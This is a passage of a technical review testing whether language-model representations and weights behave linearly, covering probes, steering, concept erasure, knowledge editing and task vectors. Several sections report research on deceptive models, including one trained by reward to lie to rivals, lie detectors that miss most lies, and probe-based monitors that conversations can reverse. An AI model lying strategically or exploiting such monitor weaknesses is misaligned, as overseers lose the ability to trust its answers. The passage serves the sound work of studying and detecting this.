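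The probe's readings seem to follow the role the model is playing. When Lampinen and colleagues replayed an argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion one showed little change, so the problem may get worse with scale. Burns and colleagues' method did no better. It often fell below chance on generic questions after a conversation, even in runs that had classified at least 90% of them correctly without one.

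Flipping the probe's sign would correct the reversed readings on questions about chakras, so those readings are still informative. But flipping it for the whole conversation would also reverse the correct readings on generic questions. A monitor would therefore need a way to identify which topics the conversation had affected.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested steering, using a different direction fitted at the point just before the model answers. Steering along it pushed the model towards "Yes" on the chakra questions when there was no preceding conversation, but towards "No" after the chakra conversation. On the consciousness questions, the effect was similar with and without the conversation. They tried only a handful of conversations, so it isn't clear how common such reversals are.

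Activations can still encode the truth when a probe's readings are reversed. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) designed a game in which a model was supposed to report a secret bit correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. One version of Gemma 2 9B had learned from rewards to lie to rivals every time. A probe trained to read the true bit only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random case with bit 1 above a random case with bit 0, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfect reversal. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

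When the listener is an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so the first probe could not distinguish them. The second result also shows that the model has more than a direction for the prescribed answer and one for the listener, because the true bit is the exclusive-or of those two, which no linear probe could compute from them. This supports the conjecture, but the prompt states the true bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt.

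Training on mixed contexts is therefore a good idea, but it isn't a general solution. Lampinen and colleagues included opposite-day examples in the training data for their improved probe, and other conversations still reversed it.

### How good are the lie detectors?

Linear lie detectors can do very well on lies similar to those in their training data, and sometimes on other kinds. Jayabahu cites earlier work in which probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on held-out cases of strategic deception.

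Detectors do much worse on a broader range of lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested them on Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. In the benchmark's hardest dataset, models falsely deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. The benchmark's standard probe for Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.12 on this dataset, so it usually rated the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies.

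Al Zami and colleagues built a direction from role-play by subtracting the average activation for honest characters from the average for deceptive ones. For three of the four models, it ranked lies better than probes trained on a single dataset. But on denials of knowledge, it mostly responded to the wording. A version built only from characters who falsely deny knowing something, and from their honest counterparts, flagged nearly every "I do not know", whether true or false.

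They therefore built another direction by putting the same scripted denial after questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer. It separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. So some models have a usable linear signal, but finding it required knowing what kind of lie to look for. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. A single universal probe improved the score by only 0.032, whereas choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact would have improved it by 0.108.

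These scores can also make detectors look more useful than they are. When Al Zami and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors they tested caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. If a model lied in one answer out of 1,000, a detector with that catch rate would find 47 of the 100 lies in 100,000 answers and raise 999 false alarms, so about one alarm in 22 would be real. It could still help in choosing which conversations to examine more closely, but it falls far short of the detector Millidge pictures, which could tell whether a model is being truthful.

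### How reliable is steering?

Early demonstrations of steering mostly reported average effects. In 2024 Tan and colleagues looked at individual inputs and found that a vector that worked on average could do nothing on some inputs and have the opposite of the intended effect on others. Some behaviours hardly responded to steering.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why steering is unreliable, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more likely to succeed when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and when the steering direction cleanly separated the positive examples from the negative ones. If the differences point in very different directions, their average describes the individual pairs poorly. For example, (1, 3) and (1, −3) average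 to (1, 0), which is about 72 degrees away from both.

Braun also found that different styles of training prompt gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. This is some evidence against the idea that each behaviour has one true direction. He concluded that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

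Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the comparison to six models and 38 datasets. They measured separation as the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the positive and negative groups. This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, the average change in the model's preference per unit of α, and so accounted for about 58% of the variance in steerability.

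Their explanation is more favourable to linearity than Braun's. In simulated data where they knew the true feature direction, the ratio correlated strongly (0.91) with how well the mean difference recovered that direction, and hardly at all with how much the features overlapped. So many behaviours may have a direction, and steering may fail because researchers estimate it badly. But every feature in the simulation was a direction by construction, so it can't show that real behaviours have one. Separation would also be poor if a behaviour had different directions in different contexts.

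Some evidence suggests that this happens. *Curveball Steering* (2026) grouped the activations from a dataset about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) into clusters and computed a steering vector for each cluster. These vectors differed substantially from the overall vector. In the equation for m, this means that the best v depends on h.

### Steering along a curve

If activations for a concept lie on a curve, a straight path between two of them passes through activations that the model normally never produces. For weekdays evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre.

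In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations for each answer to questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one answer to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. The model's prediction went through the days in order along the curve, but on the straight line it tended to jump between days that aren't neighbours, which they call "teleportation".

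They also measured how far the model's predictions strayed from those it makes without interference. Lower values are more natural.

| Concept | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The improvement averages a factor of 2.8. The results for letters and ages matter most for Millidge's conjecture, because these concepts aren't cyclic. For ages, distances between activations along the curve had a correlation of 0.999 with distances between the model's predictions. Straight-line distances had a correlation of only 0.36, although one might expect age to increase along a direction.

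Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, also found that linear steering can work poorly even for a quantity that linear probes read well. They gave a small Llama model long lists of random numbers, and it learned to predict numbers with the same mean and spread. Linear probes identified which of nine means a list had, with an accuracy of 0.87 in the first layer and 0.99 in the last. But steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 also widened the spread of the predictions, while steering along the curve mostly preserved it.

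These experiments count against Millidge's claim that one can interpolate along a direction as desired. They matter less if the goal is only to switch a behaviour on or off, because both paths have the same endpoints.

### Removing a concept

Another item on Millidge's list was that erasing a linear subspace can often remove a concept. For a single direction u of length 1, this means replacing h with h − (h·u)u, which sets the component along u to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

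*Linear Guardedness and its Implications* shows that if no linear predictor can recover a two-valued concept, then under certain assumptions a later log-linear classifier with two classes can't recover it either. This guarantee doesn't extend to classifiers with more classes, which can sometimes recover the concept indirectly.

Nonlinear methods can recover more about the concept after the erasure than linear ones can. Suppose some coordinate is always 0 for one value of the concept, and 1 or −1 with equal probability for the other. Its average is 0 in both cases, so linear regression can't use it to predict the concept, but its square reveals the concept perfectly. A commenter on Millidge's post cited *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) as evidence that this happens in real models. Ravfogel and colleagues used kernels, which let linear methods work with nonlinear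 combinations of coordinates such as squares and products. They could hide a concept from one kernel, but methods using other kernels could still recover it.

This shows that concepts have nonlinear traces, though not that the model uses them.

### The direction for misalignment

The best recent evidence for linear control comes from research on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned on insecure code may start to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Soligo and colleagues reported later that year that a direction taken from one misaligned model could suppress misalignment in others, including models fine-tuned on different data.

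Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found that a related structure exists before the harmful fine-tuning starts. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf summarised these differences with a four-dimensional subspace in each of four unrelated domains. The subspaces overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would.

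Nadaf then erased the shared subspace from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while erasing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the subspace's contribution to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misalignment that increased with the strength of the addition and reached 45.4%. Adding a random vector of the same length had no such effect.

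This is close to the erasure test that a LessWrong reader asked for in 2023. Training didn't produce broad misalignment by another route, linear or otherwise. However, the erasure also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data, so it may have blocked more than the general disposition. Nadaf tested only one model, and the structure is a small subspace, not a single direction.

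The effect of steering is proportional to its strength only up to a point. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), steering made Qwen3.5-27B most misaligned at moderate strength. Stronger steering produced fewer misaligned answers because the text became incoherent, not because the model returned to safe behaviour. Steering at layers 24 and 25 had almost no effect. *Why Steering Works* (2026) explains such declines at high strength by how far activations move from the region where they normally lie. A small step along v keeps them near that region, but a large one takes them out of it.

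## Editing and adding model weights

Nearly half the items on Millidge's list involve editing, averaging or adding weights. He took the success of these methods as a sign that the underlying features are linear. But matrix multiplication is linear in every network, and any smooth function responds roughly linearly to small changes. The methods support his conjecture only to the extent that these two facts don't explain their success.

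### Rank-one edits

The best-known editing method is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It changes a single matrix W in the feed-forward part of one layer. This matrix multiplies a vector k of neuron activations, called the key, and the layer adds the result Wk to the residual stream. ROME replaces W with

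W′ = W + uvᵀ,

where u is a column vector and vᵀ is a row vector. Multiplying by k gives

W′k = Wk + (v·k)u.

The edit adds the vector u, scaled by v·k, to the output for each key k. A key with v·k = 1 gets the full change, a key with v·k = 0.1 gets a tenth of it as a side effect, and a key at right angles to v gets none.

Suppose we want the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. We first run it on short random texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and average the keys at the last token of the name to get a key k₀. We then use gradient descent to find an output y that makes the model answer "Rome". Finally, we set u = y − Wk₀ and choose v so that v·k₀ = 1, which makes W′k₀ equal to y.

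Many vectors v satisfy that condition, and ROME picks one that limits the side effects:

v = C⁻¹k₀ / (k₀·C⁻¹k₀).

The matrix C records how large keys in ordinary text tend to be in each direction. For example, let k₀ = (1, 1), and suppose ordinary keys have a mean square of 100 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, with no correlation. If we ignored C and used v = (0.5, 0.5), an ordinary key such as (10, 0) would get five times the intended change. ROME instead uses a v of about (0.01, 0.99), which gives that key a tenth of the intended change.

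Millidge described such edits as "emphasizing a linear direction in the weights", but the algebra would be the same for a matrix of random numbers. The search for y also runs through all the later, nonlinear layers, so the method doesn't need a general direction for "located in Rome" that would work for other buildings. A successful edit shows that the key for a subject is fairly stable across contexts and fairly distinct from other keys, and that the new output has a sensible effect on the later layers.

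In the original tests, edits usually carried over to rephrased prompts and had little effect on similar subjects. Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, one at a time, restoring the weights after each edit. The edited model rated the new answer above the true one in 100.0% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was rephrased. For similar subjects that the edit shouldn't have changed, it rated the true answer higher 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him working with "a fellow physician", but it still gave the physicist Robert Millikan's field as astronomy, the same wrong answer as before the edit.

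### How far does an edit reach?

The LessWrong critique *But is it really in ROME?* found that the Eiffel Tower edit worked only when the prompt included the tower's name. When it did, the edited GPT-2 gave directions to the tower past the Colosseum. But it completed "The famous tower in Paris is called the" with "Eiffel Tower", and the same sentence about Rome with "Colosseum". These two prompts don't contain the tower's name, so they don't produce the edited key. In another test, an edit to what cheese is made from had no effect on the French word "fromage", while an edit to cheddar affected cheese even more than cheddar.

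An edit can also take effect regardless of the rest of the sentence. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine recent editing methods on four datasets, and all nine failed on negated questions. After an edit that made English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Most methods of this kind take the key from the last token of the subject, as ROME does. A language model processes text from left to right, so the key at "Darrieux" is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not". The edit therefore adds the same vector, and only the later layers could process the two sentences differently.

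Standard tests seem to have hidden some of these weaknesses. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that single ROME edits on a question-answering dataset scored 0.955 in the usual evaluation but 0.585 in one closer to real use.

The shared key also makes it hard to edit several facts about one subject. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) found that two facts about the same subject have keys with a cosine similarity close to 1, and that editing the second damages the edit to the first. Making both edits at once doesn't help, because the layer would then have to map one key to two different outputs, which no function can do (*MEMIT-Merge*, 2025).

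Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured the side effects of ROME and four other methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed with the edit did, but the models also lost 64.7% of the nearby facts that should have stayed, such as the nationality of a player whose team had changed. The damage to more distant facts is probably smaller. Losses were more common when a fact's key lay closer to the edited key. This is only a correlation, but the term (v·k)u predicts it. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) found that side effects also fade with distance for eight methods that make a model forget a topic, so the pattern isn't limited to rank-one edits.

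### Many edits in a row

After n edits, the output for an unrelated key k has shifted by

(v₁·k)u₁ + … + (vₙ·k)uₙ.

Side effects that are harmless one at a time can add up. Suppose there are 100 edits of equal size in unrelated directions, and each has an overlap of 0.1 with k. The total shift is then about √100 × 0.1 = 1, as large as a deliberate edit.

How soon this happens depends heavily on the implementation. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that after 25 successive ROME edits, GPT-2 XL scored zero both on keeping earlier edits and on leaving other facts unchanged. MEMIT, a successor that spreads each change over several layers, showed no collapse in the same test on GPT-J. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes ROME's early collapse to a flaw in its code. With a corrected version, the model went through 5,000 edits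 without collapsing, though its performance on other tasks slowly declined. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested ROME on models that don't generate text strictly from left to right. After 100 edits, about 99% still worked, but the score for leaving other facts unchanged had fallen to about 73%.

Longer sequences of edits still destroy models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* that Llama 3 8B scored close to zero on general language tests after 3,000 MEMIT edits. With AlphaEdit, a method designed to protect existing knowledge, the collapse came after 8,000. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces of different strengths, and they attribute the collapse to repeated edits gradually rotating the strongest pieces. These pieces made up only 5% of the total strength but were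 enough by themselves to recover about 63% of the model's original performance. When Zhang and colleagues removed the part of each edit that touched them, the models kept about 86% of their performance after 10,000 edits. This supports the use of linear tools, since a linear filter prevented most of the damage, but it is little evidence about whether individual facts have directions.

### Averaging and merging

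Millidge also cited the success of averaging weights, either across checkpoints from one training run or across different models. If a network's output were linear in its weights, averaging two models' weights would average their outputs. But a merged model can work well without this linearity, as long as the loss (the error that training minimises) is low halfway between the two sets of weights. It is enough for both sets to lie in the same broad, flat basin of good solutions.

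As an example, suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and computes f(x) = abx. If the correct output is x, every solution with ab = 1 is perfect.

- The weights (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1) both give 0.99x. Their average is (1, 1), which gives exactly x.
- The weights (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) are both perfect. Their average is (1.25, 1.25), which gives about 1.56x.
- The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both perfect. Their average is (0, 0), which gives 0 for every input.

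In the first case, the average beats both models because the function is nonlinear in its weights. A linear function would have given 0.99x again. This could explain Millidge's observation that an average of checkpoints can outperform every individual checkpoint, if late checkpoints are scattered around the bottom of one basin. Models fine-tuned from the same starting weights also tend to stay close together. That may apply to many of the Stable Diffusion models that Millidge called "totally different", since hobbyists often fine-tune them from the same few releases.

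The other two cases concern mode connectivity, the existence of a low-loss path between two solutions. A curve of perfect solutions connects (2, 0.5) to (0.5, 2), although the straight line between them leaves that curve. No such curve connects (1, 1) to (−1, −1), because a and b would have to pass through zero. A commenter on *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* cited a study as evidence that language models often have unconnected solutions, which correspond to different ways of making the same decisions.

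Millidge hadn't yet read the study, but replied that symmetries make solutions unconnected by default, and that the solutions become "connected and linear again" once we account for this. In the example, flipping both signs turns (−1, −1) into (1, 1) without changing the function. In a real network, we can likewise reorder the neurons in a layer. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) note in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* that averaging can help even models trained from scratch, if researchers align them first.

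That answers part of the objection. But a symmetry leaves the function unchanged, so it can't turn a classifier that relies on the background into one that relies on the shape of the object. If two models differ in this way, aligning them doesn't guarantee that their average will work. If the average does work, we learn about the loss between the two sets of weights, not about how either model represents shape.

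LoRAs (low-rank adapters) raise a similar issue. A LoRA leaves the original matrix W alone and adds a trained update BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. For a fixed input x, two of them add exactly within one layer:

(W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)x = Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x.

They interact across layers, since an adapter in a later layer receives an input that the other adapter has already changed. Even without any nonlinear operations, changing two successive matrices by Δ₁ and Δ₂ gives

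(W₂ + Δ₂)(W₁ + Δ₁) = W₂W₁ + W₂Δ₁ + Δ₂W₁ + Δ₂Δ₁.

If each change is a tenth of the size of the original weights, the interaction Δ₂Δ₁ is only about a tenth as large as the separate effects, but it becomes as large as them if the changes are as large as the weights. Millidge wrote that mixing LoRAs "works about how you would expect", though this may be mainly because the updates are small.

### A direct test with task vectors

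Task vectors allow a much better test. The task vector for task t is

τₜ = θₜ − θ₀,

where θ₀ is the list of all the weights before fine-tuning and θₜ is the list afterwards. To combine several tasks, we add their vectors to the original weights:

θ = θ₀ + α(τ₁ + … + τₙ),

where α sets the strength. Subtracting a task vector can make the model forget the task.

Researchers had suggested that this works because fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the output is linear in the change. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the idea on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They replaced each model with its first-order approximation around the original weights,

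f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τ·∇f(x; θ₀),

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. The approximation is exactly linear in τ but still nonlinear in the image x. They then added the vectors for eight image-classification tasks, including cars, traffic signs and handwritten digits, and tuned α separately for each version. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Model | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
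|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4 | 75.5 | 85.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, linearised afterwards | 57.1 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Fine-tuning in linearised form | 76.5 | 81.3 | 88.5 |

When ViT-B/32 is linearised after ordinary fine-tuning, it keeps only 8.7 of the 23.0 points that the task vectors added, or 38%. ViT-L/14, the largest of the three models, keeps 52%. If fine-tuning were effectively linear in the weights, linearising the model afterwards would change almost nothing, so the linear part explains some of the effect but not all of it.

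The models fine-tuned in linearised form did best. Subtracting a task vector also removed unwanted abilities from them more effectively. In ViT-B/32, it lowered average accuracy on the unwanted task to 10.9%, compared with 24.0% for ordinary fine-tuning, while preserving at least 95% of the accuracy on a control task. Linearity in the weights is evidently useful, but researchers had to impose it during fine-tuning.

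### Why task vectors add up

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that task vectors add up when the weights are disentangled, meaning that each vector changes the output only on inputs from its own task. In symbols,

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + αₙτₙ) = g₀(x) + g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + … + gₙ(x; αₙτₙ),

where gₜ is zero for inputs outside task t, and g₀ is zero for inputs that belong to any of the tasks.

This is a sum, but the terms need not be linear. Suppose the output is α₁² on pictures of cars and α₂³ on handwritten digits. We can add the two task vectors without interference, but doubling α₁ quadruples the output for cars.

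Linearity doesn't guarantee disentanglement either. In a linearised model, adding τ₂ changes the output by α₂τ₂·∇f(x; θ₀), which can be large on inputs from task 1. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found a clear case when they started from random weights instead of pre-trained ones. Linearised ViT-B/32 models fine-tuned on single tasks averaged 27.8%, but adding the eight task vectors gave 3.8%, no better than the untrained network. Task arithmetic failed even though these models were exactly linear in their weights, so its success must depend largely on something that pre-training provides.

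One candidate is that pre-trained models use different features for different tasks. In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) proved that this would be sufficient if the first-order approximation held, but they acknowledge that real tasks usually share features. They also found that the columns of CLIP's weight matrices are nearly perpendicular, as their theory predicts. This is weak evidence for the theory, because random vectors in 768 dimensions are also typically within about two degrees of perpendicular.

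In *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026) show how much interference there is in ordinary models. When they added the eight task vectors to ViT-B/32 at full strength (α = 1), accuracy fell to 32.0%, below the 48.4% the model had before any fine-tuning. With the best α it rose to 73.5%. Linearised fine-tuning reached 78.8%, and adding a penalty that discouraged each task vector from changing the output on other tasks' inputs raised this to 86.0%, compared with an average of 90.9% for eight separate models. The last two methods both used linearised models, so the extra 7.2 points came from reducing interference, not from making the model more linear. The gains were smaller on six language tasks with T5-base, where ordinary fine-tuning scored 75.7%, linearised fine-tuning 76.9%, and the version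 with the penalty 78.7%.

### The neural tangent kernel

Millidge's explanation for linearity in the weights was "some NTK-like theory". The neural tangent kernel compares two inputs by the dot product of their gradients:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀).

A large kernel value means that training on x also changes the output for x′ a lot. In the theory, wider networks move less from their initial weights during training. In the limit of infinite width, the first-order approximation becomes exact and the kernel stays fixed. Millidge speculated that representations start out linear because of the random initialisation, and that the weights stay close enough to their initial values during training to preserve this linearity.

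One commenter on his post objected, citing research showing that the kernels of realistic networks change throughout training, and that no fixed kernel, whether from the start or the middle of training, reproduces how performance improves with scale. Another pointed out that the theory leaves out feature learning. If the hidden layers barely change, a feature such as "this statement is true" must already exist by chance in the randomly initialized network. This is a serious problem for Millidge's use of the theory, because the directions he hoped to find are learned features. He agreed that the explanation is "bad in its specifics", but still thought the theory useful at a very coarse level.

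Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the theory on fine-tuning, where it is more plausible because training starts from weights that already encode useful features. The linear approximation recovered only about 40–50% of the gain from fine-tuning. Their results fit better with another commenter's suggestion that networks are mostly linear locally but not globally, and that the local linearity makes weight averaging possible. In ViT-B/32, pairs of task vectors interfered little near the pre-trained weights, but more once their coefficients exceeded 1.
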